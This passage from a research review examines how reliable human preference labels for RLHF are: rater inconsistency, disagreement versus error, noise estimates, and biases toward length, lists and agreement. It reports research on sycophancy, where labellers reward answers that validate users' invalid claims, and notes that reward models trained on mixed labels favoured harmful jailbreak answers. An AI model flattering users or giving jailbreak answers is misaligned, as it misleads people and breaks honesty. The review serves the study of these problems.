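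The 44 inconsistent pairs have a similar limitation. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings from different occasions, but after the opening turn PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side, and these were sometimes identical. One published example is a reply that thanks the user and mentions tips on "better investing your money". A model is very unlikely to write exactly the same sentence in two separate conversations, so the participant almost certainly saw both copies at once.

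That participant gave one copy 100 and the other 50. The slider starts at 50, and Kirk and colleagues found a spike there from people who had not moved it. The participant may have rated one copy and ignored the other, which would make the gap a measurement artifact, although the researchers called it a non-attitude. A score of 50 also appears in the "Hello" example and in at least two others. Untouched sliders can't explain every case, because one person scored an accurate answer about geocaching at 89 and 15, and the "Hello" scores include both 10 and 100.

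Ghafouri and colleagues also state that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar items they rated. This fits poorly with the overall rate of 20%. It is much closer to the result of a robustness check in the paper's appendix, where 55% of 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent. That many pairs probably include different answers to the same prompt, since participants scored up to four of those at the start of every conversation, and a person with preferences should give different answers different scores.

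### The same request in different words

PluriHarms contains no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test the effect of wording. They found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings, which gave 673 comparisons by 100 people. The two harm ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 0–100 scale in 240 comparisons (36%).

But the researchers judged that the two prompts make the same request in only three of the seven pairs. In each of the other four, one prompt asks for something worse, such as a more graphic story about children who torment a cat, so a person with stable views should rate the two prompts differently. In about 106 of the 240 comparisons, the person rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, a result the paper's appendix classes as consistent.

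The three equivalent pairs are a better test. In 47 of their 281 comparisons (17%), the ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

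| Equivalent pair | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Large gaps were about equally common for the reactor and the app. For the app, some people rated the first wording higher and others the second, so the gaps nearly cancelled in the average. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points. Only the reactor pair therefore seems to show a systematic effect of wording, which more raters would not remove.

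One pair is limited evidence, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Someone could reasonably object that "ignoring alarms" sounds more reckless than a plan to maximise power. Without exact repeats, we also cannot know how much the ratings would have differed if the wording had stayed the same. Li and colleagues add that all their PluriHarms raters were based in the United States and that the prompts are only in English.

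### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

According to the abstract of *Position*, filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. This is the main evidence that inconsistency matters in practice, but the paper uses a new definition of inconsistency that doesn't involve repeated or reworded items.

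Ghafouri and colleagues had three AI models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected for a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

A ratio of 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most people's average ratio was below 1, which suggests their judgments had some structure.

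A high ratio can also be a sign of careful judgment. Someone who rates a question about how to recognise self-harm 15 and a request for methods 95 has a large variance on that theme, while someone who rates both 95 has none. People with higher ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65), and the researchers conclude that unstable raters are more permissive. But it may instead be that people who distinguish between prompts on the same theme call fewer of them very harmful.

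Both headline numbers also seem too high. The 13 points are the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would change the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict. Verdicts changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so removing the less consistent half flipped 11.3% of the verdicts. The 18.6% figure is almost exactly the two counts combined, 28 out of 150.

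Removing a random half of the raters would probably flip some verdicts, especially for prompts with average ratings near 50, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it remains an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would produce a better reward model.

### Ratings are not choices

Neither dataset directly shows how stable preference labels are, because participants rated items one by one on a scale. A preference label depends only on which answer ranks higher. If someone's score for an answer rises from 63 one day to 85 the next, the label changes when the other answer scores 70 on both days, but not when it scores 20.

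*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing choices. The study brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years after the original. In each of four conversations, a participant talked with four unnamed models at once, then rated them on a slider and ranked them. The ratings and the ranking agreed on the best model 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The average rank correlation between the two methods (Kendall's tau) was 0.57. If nobody gave tied ratings, preference labels made from the ratings would contradict labels made from the rankings for a little over one pair in five, even though the same person gave both within minutes. This resembles Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding about gambles, but many of the contradictions may come from pairs of models that the participant liked about equally.

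The participants' general views were much steadier. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own old statement, and 47% edited theirs, though the edits were mostly small. A person can know what they want from an AI in general and still be unsure which of two similar answers provides it.

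### Carelessness and better statistics

Inattention would be a simpler explanation for all of this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. They also found that age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics barely predicted inconsistency in PluriHarms, and that the theme of the prompts mattered more than who rated them. These findings make it less likely that a few careless workers are to blame, but someone who passes an attention check can still overlook a slider ten minutes later.

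They also argue that inconsistency depends on the kind of content, which inattention alone would not predict. For instance, they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but none of the inconsistent ratings on value-laden topics. However, they classified the greetings this way largely because they could not imagine what preference anyone might have about a greeting, so the pattern partly reflects their own rule.

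Another objection is that statistical methods can already handle unreliable labels, for example by adding estimates of each labeller's reliability or each item's difficulty to the Bradley-Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models could fit many of the patterns. They also accept that a constructed preference can be useful for training. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a score gap of about 1.1.

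They reply that a single measure of noise hides differences that matter. A non-attitude contains no preference, so repeating the question won't help estimate one. A label that depends on wording or screen position follows a pattern, but the reward model shouldn't learn it. Developers would want to discard non-attitudes and repair the tasks that produce labels of the second kind.

This is convincing in principle, but it requires someone to tell the cases apart. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a person with no view and a person with a very unstable one can give identical ratings. They also find that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgments, which ordinary noise models handle poorly, but this result depends on their measure of variance within themes.

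### Most datasets can't be tested

Ghafouri and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same person had rated similar prompts in both. More widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items, reworded items or records of time that the tests need. This may be the paper's most important observation, because it means nobody can currently say how common non-attitudes are in the labels most researchers train on.

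A dataset that contains only prompts, answers and winners can't show whether a labeller's choices are stable over time or depend on wording or order. Testing stability requires the same labeller to see the same pair in separate sessions. Testing wording requires someone to write equivalent versions of a prompt or an instruction. Testing order requires the labeller to see the two answers in both positions, and the dataset to record the position of each answer. Without these tests, neither critics nor defenders of HH-RLHF can show whether it is full of choices that reflect no preference.

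Anyone can rerun an AI judge a few minutes later, but a person who sees the same pair again too soon may repeat the earlier choice from memory. The labelling plan therefore has to include the repeats from the start, which adds some cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing at least 20 other items before repeating a pair.

### Whether stress at work shifts the labels

A labeller may also have a real preference that changes with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people who work under sustained stress gradually come to prefer different answers. Someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse, grief and self-harm might start to favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over replies that also suggest where to find help. They might read this material in the preference work itself or in content moderation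 they also do.

Unlike a coin-flip choice between two greetings, such a change has a direction. Let $p_0$ be the chance that labellers choose the comforting answer under normal conditions, $f$ the share of labels that people make under stress, and $\delta$ the change that stress causes. The overall chance is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If stress affects 20% of the labels and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points in those cases, the overall preference for that answer rises from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this adds 0.12 to the score gap between the two answers. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this increase.

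Labellers who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may also change together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey statistics. If labellers work in groups of $n$ and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, the effective number of independent labellers is the actual number divided by $1 + (n-1)\rho$. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 labellers provide about as much independent information as 48. Labellers in the same group may also agree, which would make the shift hard to notice by comparing only their labels.

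All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not study any labellers. They say that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they know of no public data on how many people do both moderation and preference ranking.

They plan a pilot study to test whether software can reliably measure the comforting style. It would compare a Tulu 3 model's answers to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness, at three stages of training. The pilot can't show that stress changes human labels, partly because GPT-4o supplied the ratings behind Tulu 3's preference labels.

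Only one of their five predictions is directly about labellers. It is that the more distressing material a person has seen, the more they will prefer unconditional comfort. To test this, a researcher would need a company's records of who labelled what and when, and of any changes to the prompts, instructions or models, since these could also make labels drift. Repeated items would help here too, because if labellers saw the same pair before and after a week of distressing prompts, a change in their choices could not be due to a change in the answers.

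## Telling labelling errors from real disagreement

When two people label the same pair of answers and choose differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. The labels look the same in both cases. A developer would want to correct a mistake, but if the two people prefer answers of different lengths, for example, the developer might instead want an assistant that asks the user how long an answer should be.

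*Random error* is a slip that is equally likely on every pair, such as clicking the wrong button. *Item-dependent error* is a mistake that is more likely on some pairs than others. Almost everyone notices when an answer is in the wrong language, but many people miss a wrong sign in the ninth line of a derivation. In *real disagreement*, two people understand both answers and still prefer different ones.

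### How often labellers agree

The best-known agreement rates are old and compare different things. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues reported a lower figure for HH-RLHF, about 63%, but it measures agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers, not between two crowdworkers.

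A researcher's label isn't necessarily a better standard than a labeller's. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other only 73%.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer science course relabel 720 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, with two people on each pair. They could choose either reply or answer that neither was better. The two people gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and chose opposite replies on 19%. On the other 22%, only one of them had a preference. If everyone without a preference had flipped a coin, agreement would have been at most about 70%.

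In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a 2024 dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts differed 50.1% of the time, but this rate isn't directly comparable with the first study's because they used a five-point scale instead of two options.

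AI labellers can agree closely. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had four AI judges annotate the same legal answers and built preference labels from each judge's annotations. The direction of preference stayed the same for 91.7% of pairs and reversed for 1.2%.

| Labels | Who is compared | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Two labellers | 72% | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
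| Summaries, 2020 | Labeller and researcher | 77% | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two labellers | 72.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | Crowdworker and researcher | About 63% | Bai and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF relabelled, 2025 | Two students, "neither" allowed | 59% | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
| Research reports, 2026 | Two experts | 71.4% | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
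| MultiPref, analysed in 2026 | Two experts, five options | 49.9% | Jha |
| Legal answers, 2026 | Labels built from different AI judges | 91.7% | *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* |

People often cite a wider range of 15% to 42%, which comes from a table of disagreement rates in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). The paper calls these rates "noise", meaning disagreement with a ground truth such as an expert's preference. But only one row is about human labellers, and it gives a noise rate of 19–37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench. The other rows are about AI labellers and reward models, and several use ordinary human labels as the ground truth. If those human labels were wrong 16% of the time, an AI labeller that made no errors would seem to have a noise rate of 16%.

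### Why 73% agreement has two readings

Suppose that one answer in each pair is better, and that each labeller independently picks the worse one with probability $e$. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

Agreement of 73% gives an $e$ of about 0.16, so roughly one label in six would be wrong.

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 16% of people prefer the other answer. Two people chosen at random agree when both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which has a probability of 0.84² + 0.16², again about 73%. Because the formula is the same, collecting more labels of this kind can't distinguish a 16% error rate from a 16% minority. When a dataset has only one label per pair, as most of HH-RLHF does, nobody can even calculate the agreement rate.

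In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved a general version of this result. If each person makes one anonymous forced choice, we can learn how many people choose each answer but not why. An even split could come from people guessing, from two equal camps with firm views, or from people who like both answers equally and had to pick one.

Majority voting can raise agreement whether labellers make random mistakes or really disagree, so the increase alone doesn't show which is happening. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Random mistakes cancelling out could explain this. If everyone, including the researchers, erred independently often enough to produce 72% agreement, a majority of three would match a researcher about 78% of the time. But a population with a firm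 minority of 17% would produce the same 78%, because three people usually include at least two from the majority.

Even the 16% is uncertain, because error rates can vary from pair to pair. Labellers might err on only 2% of one half of the pairs and 47% of the other half, which is close to guessing. They would still agree on 73% of pairs, but their average error rate would be about 25%. Depending on how the errors are spread, 73% agreement is compatible with any average error rate from 16% to 27%. This assumes that labellers err independently. If they tend to believe the same confidently stated falsehoods, they will agree on wrong labels, and the true error rate can be higher still.

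There is some evidence that labellers agree less on harder comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. In MultiPref, however, Jha found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two competing models were far apart in quality as when they were close. But a strong model can give a poor answer, so the gap between two models is only a rough guide to how difficult a particular pair is.

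The highest accuracy a reward model can reach also depends on how errors or minority tastes are spread across pairs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels. That is the right limit if people split evenly on some pairs and agree completely on the rest. If every pair has a minority of 17%, a model that always picks the majority's answer would match 83% of individual labels. The model in that study reached 65.7%, which is about 6 points below the limit in the first case and 17 points below it in the second.

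### Information that could separate the two

The most direct test is to ask the same person again. In the example above, if everyone errs 16% of the time, a person's second label will contradict the first on 27% of pairs, just as another person's label would. If there is a firm minority and nobody errs, a person will never contradict their earlier label. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the two rates isolates lasting disagreement:

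$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Each $D$ is a rate of disagreement. $\tau$ is the variance across people of each person's average choice over many repeats, where choosing one answer counts as +1 and choosing the other counts as −1. In the example, $\tau$ is 0 if all the disagreement is random error and about 0.54 if all of it is lasting.

The formula assumes that a person's view doesn't change between the two labels and that the second choice doesn't depend on the first. If people repeat a choice from memory, the formula will overstate lasting disagreement. Interpreting disagreement between people therefore requires knowing how inconsistent individual labellers are, which Ghafouri and colleagues studied for its own sake.

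Dsouza and Kovatchev ran a test close to this one on HH-RLHF. Each person judged the same material twice, once by choosing between two replies and once by rating each reply alone. Different people favoured opposite replies on 19% of pairs when choosing and 14% when rating. The same person's choice and ratings favoured opposite replies on 12% of pairs. At face value, most of the disagreement between people was not lasting, but the change of format probably caused some of the self-contradictions, so the lasting part may be larger. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) kept the format the same and found that people chose the same side again after three days in 68% of comparisons, though this rests on ten people and 75 comparisons.

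Diagnosing individual pairs by repeating labels is expensive. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 anonymous labels for each pair and up to 64 repeats, far more than any dataset described here. Repeating labels for a random sample of pairs is more realistic, and it would estimate the average amount of lasting disagreement without showing which pairs people disagree about. A "no preference" option would also help identify people who liked both answers equally, if they use it honestly.

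Annotators can give the same wrong label every time, so even a perfect repeat test can't distinguish a consistent preference from a consistent misconception. Saravanan and colleagues warn that lasting disagreement isn't always a difference in values worth preserving.

Knowing who gave each label can help even when no pair is labelled twice. If someone who rejected a long answer on one pair also chose the shorter answer on fifty others, the first choice was probably not a slip. This method needs many labels from each person, and it assumes that people's tastes carry over from one pair to another and that position bias doesn't explain the pattern.

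Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the fifth group. The small drop suggests that no group had very unusual preferences, but individual differences could have averaged out within each group.

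Jha also used labeller identities to compare MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers. In 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Random labelling errors alone could produce much of this disagreement, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If all four people were choosing between two options and each erred independently 16% of the time, the groups would choose opposite winners in about 7% of the cases where both were unanimous. This estimate is only a rough comparison because MultiPref also allows ties.

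The reasons labellers give for their choices can reveal an error directly. A reviewer can look up whether "the second answer gives the wrong dose" is true, but can't do the same for "the second answer is too long". Reasons help only if labellers know why they chose an answer and report it truthfully. Someone who chose on a vague impression may invent a reason afterwards because the form requires one.

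Items with known answers give the clearest measure of error. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) collected five choices for each of 266 common misconceptions. Labellers chose between a helpful, truthful reply and a sycophantic one, which goes along with the user's mistaken belief. Knowing which reply is truthful makes it possible to calculate each labeller's accuracy. It also exposes errors that agreement rates hide, since five labellers who share a misconception agree perfectly.

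Such an error rate applies to a whole dataset only if people label the other pairs as accurately as the test items. That is doubtful here because the workers were told not to check facts with outside sources.

### The case for keeping disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that most disagreement between labellers is not error. It studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people rated each pair of answers. In 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, people preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out samples with high disagreement, so it showed more agreement than there was among NVIDIA's labellers.

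Three of the researchers then read 50 pairs with conflicting labels from each dataset and noted the likely causes, allowing several per pair. Differences in length were the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear prompts accounted for 20% and 22%. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database and another printed a command prompt, and the user could have wanted either.

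These causes are plausible, but they are the researchers' interpretations of the pairs. Answers often differ in length even when all labellers prefer the same one, so a length difference in a pair they disagree on doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when people disagreed over them as when people agreed. This happened even when they trained the models on every label instead of the majority's choice. Training a policy on such scores rewards it almost as much for adopting one side's taste as for avoiding a plain mistake.

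*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses mathematically what happens when a reward model learns a single score from people with different preferences. The paper uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't available to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, income or instructions. In its example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This saves most users a moment of reading, but a poor student who doesn't hear about the grant could miss out on a lot of money.

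Suppose that 80% of users are well off, and that including the information in an answer makes each of them 1 point worse off but each of the others 10 points better off. Including it raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the choices favor the answer without it, and the Bradley-Terry model counts each choice once, however much the person cares, so it scores the answer with the information about 1.4 points below the other.

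Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when there are more than two answers, the Bradley-Terry scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. They assumed unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

The rule can give the highest score to one answer even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 55 of 100 people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers 55% of the time. B beats A 45% of the time and C every time, for an average of 72.5%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. Without C, A would have come first, because with only two answers the rule is an ordinary majority vote.

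Siththaranjan and colleagues also found conditions under which hidden context does no harm. If hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to the value of every answer, then with enough data the scores rank answers by their average value to people. Random error can meet this condition, which supports the view that much random error is harmless. A division between rich and poor students does not meet it, because the division affects some answers much more than others. They also proved that, in general, no method can recover the average values from choices alone, no matter how many choices are collected.

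Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels, to train reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. When they trained on only one kind of label, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they mixed the two kinds without marking which was which, it explained only 53%. The method had detected the hidden conflict, but two opposed sets of instructions are easier to detect than most differences of taste. A wide range of scores also doesn't show whether people disagreed or made mistakes, and the researchers' definition of hidden context includes random slips as well.

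The conflict made ordinary single-score models more likely to prefer harmful answers to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving such answers. The model trained on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, and the model trained on the mixture did so in 25.1%.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds a political objection to pooling labels. It cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups, and it treats choosing how to combine labels as a value judgment, whether or not developers discuss it.

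### Some disagreement is plain error

Some dissenting labels are probably mistakes. Zhang and colleagues listed errors in the answers, such as invented facts, among the causes of disagreement for 14% of the pairs that labellers disagreed on in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some labellers presumably missed the errors, though others may have noticed them and given them less weight.

Badly designed tasks cause disagreement too. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset paper, reports that researchers and labellers disagreed so much about what counts as harmless that a large portion of the ranking data was unusable. Changing the procedure raised agreement by about 15% without requiring anyone to change their values.

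Dsouza and Kovatchev found something similar when they looked for pairs of replies that strongly divided people. The pairs that divided people choosing between replies had only about a 25% overlap with those that divided people rating each reply on its own. If people held firm opposing views about a pair, one would expect it to divide them in both formats. The study's instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so some people may have judged helpfulness the first time and safety the second.

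*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts, a difference one would expect if taste mattered. Taste can hardly explain all the disagreement, though, since experts on law were also far from perfect agreement.

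It can be difficult to say what counts as an error in a judgment about harm. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) compared two sets of judgments on 400 items from HH-RLHF and found a kappa of 0.50. In one item, a user asked a chatbot about the Black Lives Matter movement, and the chatbot replied that it wished the movement were less confrontational. One annotator called this harmful and another called it acceptable. They may have different politics, or they may disagree only about whether "harmful" covers a mildly expressed opinion. A clearer definition of "harmful" would settle a disagreement about what the word covers, but not one about politics.

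### What estimated noise rates assume

Some researchers estimate how many labels are wrong without relabelling the data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the following estimates for five public datasets.

| Dataset | What people or models recorded | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 1.4% |
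| HelpSteer | Ratings of helpfulness | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's overall scores | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Choices between two replies | 39.0% |
| SHP | Preferences between Reddit comments | 47.8% |

Optimal transport is a mathematical method for matching one distribution to another so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Pan and colleagues use it to match a reward model's predictions with the recorded labels. The difference is large if the texts differ in meaning or if the predicted score differs from the label. Their method can leave a fixed share of the labels unmatched and ignores those in training, assuming that the labels with the largest differences are probably wrong.

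The estimates in the table come from Cleanlab, an existing program for finding mislabelled data, rather than from the method itself. Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab's estimate to decide how many labels to leave out. Cleanlab flags a label when a model that has not trained on that example confidently predicts a different one. The estimated noise rate is the fraction of examples flagged.

This procedure treats an unexpected label as a wrong one. If most people in a dataset prefer long answers, a careful labeller who likes short ones will produce many unexpected labels. A mistake that nearly everyone makes is easy to predict, so Cleanlab would not flag it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may similarly fail when errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference.

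The theory also assumes that answers with similar meanings should get similar scores. That is reasonable for two polite greetings, but not for two proofs that are nearly identical except that one has a wrong sign. The correct label for such a pair may look like noise.

The high figures for HH-RLHF and SHP probably have another cause. Pan and colleagues' models score one answer at a time, and their count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is about twice its number of comparisons, so they seem to have treated every chosen reply as good and every rejected reply as bad. But a chosen reply only had to be better than its rival, so it could still be bad. A model that gave such a reply a low score would contradict the label even though the labeller made no mistake. The three datasets with low estimates all contain ratings of single answers, so the differences between datasets may reflect the form of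 the data more than the care of the labellers.

Other results also make it hard to read these figures as shares of wrong choices. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were random flips, no model could match more than about 52% of them. But one reward model in Gao and colleagues' table disagreed with only 26.3% of SHP's labels, so it matched about 74%. For HH-RLHF the limit would be 61%, but AI labellers have matched roughly 70%.

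Shen and colleagues also suspected that HH-RLHF has more wrong labels than other datasets. When they reversed some labels, reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence sooner than models trained on UltraFeedback. But they found that the two replies in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be much more alike. A reward model might be unsure about such pairs even if every label were right.

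## Systematic biases in what labellers choose

Suppose that a short answer and a padded version of it are equally good, and that labellers choose between them at random. Out of 100 labels, the longer answer will usually get between 40 and 60. Out of 10,000, it will usually get between 4,900 and 5,100, so the score gap that a reward model learns shrinks towards zero, as it should. Now suppose that the longer answer looks more thorough, which gives every labeller a 55% chance of choosing it. Its share of $n$ labels is then about

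$$0.5 + b \pm \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

where $b$ is the shared pull, here 0.05, and the last term is the typical size of the random error. Collecting more labels shrinks only the last term. The Bradley-Terry score gap settles near ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20 instead of zero, and extra labels just make that figure more precise.

Majority voting can amplify a bias that labellers share. If the shorter answer is better but each labeller independently has a 55% chance of choosing the longer one, a majority vote among three labellers will be wrong 57% of the time, and a vote among 101 will be wrong about 84% of the time.

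### Length and formatting

The best-known bias is towards longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence from several preference datasets that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones. The effect is often small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest difference in length between chosen and rejected answers, and little influence from politeness or sentiment. *PIKA* (2025) measured the bias in labels from a reward model. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, the chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest candidate was chosen 30.8% of the time, compared with the roughly 20% expected if length made no difference.

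A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment with two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both made the models worse at predicting preferences overall, and the models' failure rate more than doubled on prompts where labellers favoured the longer answer.

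Calling a preference a bias requires a separate measure of quality. For answers about clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) used scores for safety-critical qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to score lower on these qualities.

Researchers can also hold the content roughly fixed and change one feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. A language model rewrote each answer to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had been rewritten, so the side effects of rewriting were less likely to decide which one people preferred. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority's choice counted.

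Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 ordinary pairs from the training data of several open reward models. When only one answer used a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The link between lists and preference was substantially stronger in the rewritten pairs than in the ordinary ones, while the link for jargon was weaker. People therefore seem to like lists for their own sake, whereas some of jargon's apparent appeal may come from other things experts put in their answers. But the researchers point out that people also notice a feature more easily when nothing else differs.

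Labellers may be influenced by things that don't appear in the text of the answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote on pairs of answers, warns that users may favour the model that replies faster, but doesn't measure this. If they do, a dataset without response times would show only an unexplained preference for certain models.

### Agreement with the user

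In 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested whether labellers prefer answers that agree with the user. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the labellers' choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the strongest effects, though not always the strongest. Being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

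That analysis counted agreement with both true and false beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader's verdict on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

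The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a Meta dataset in which people in five countries picked the best of four answers.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
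| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, people favoured agreement much more strongly when a user's factual claim was right than when a moral claim was wrong. This weakens the common explanation that chatbots flatter people because labellers like flattery. Chatbot Arena fits that explanation better, since its voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid.

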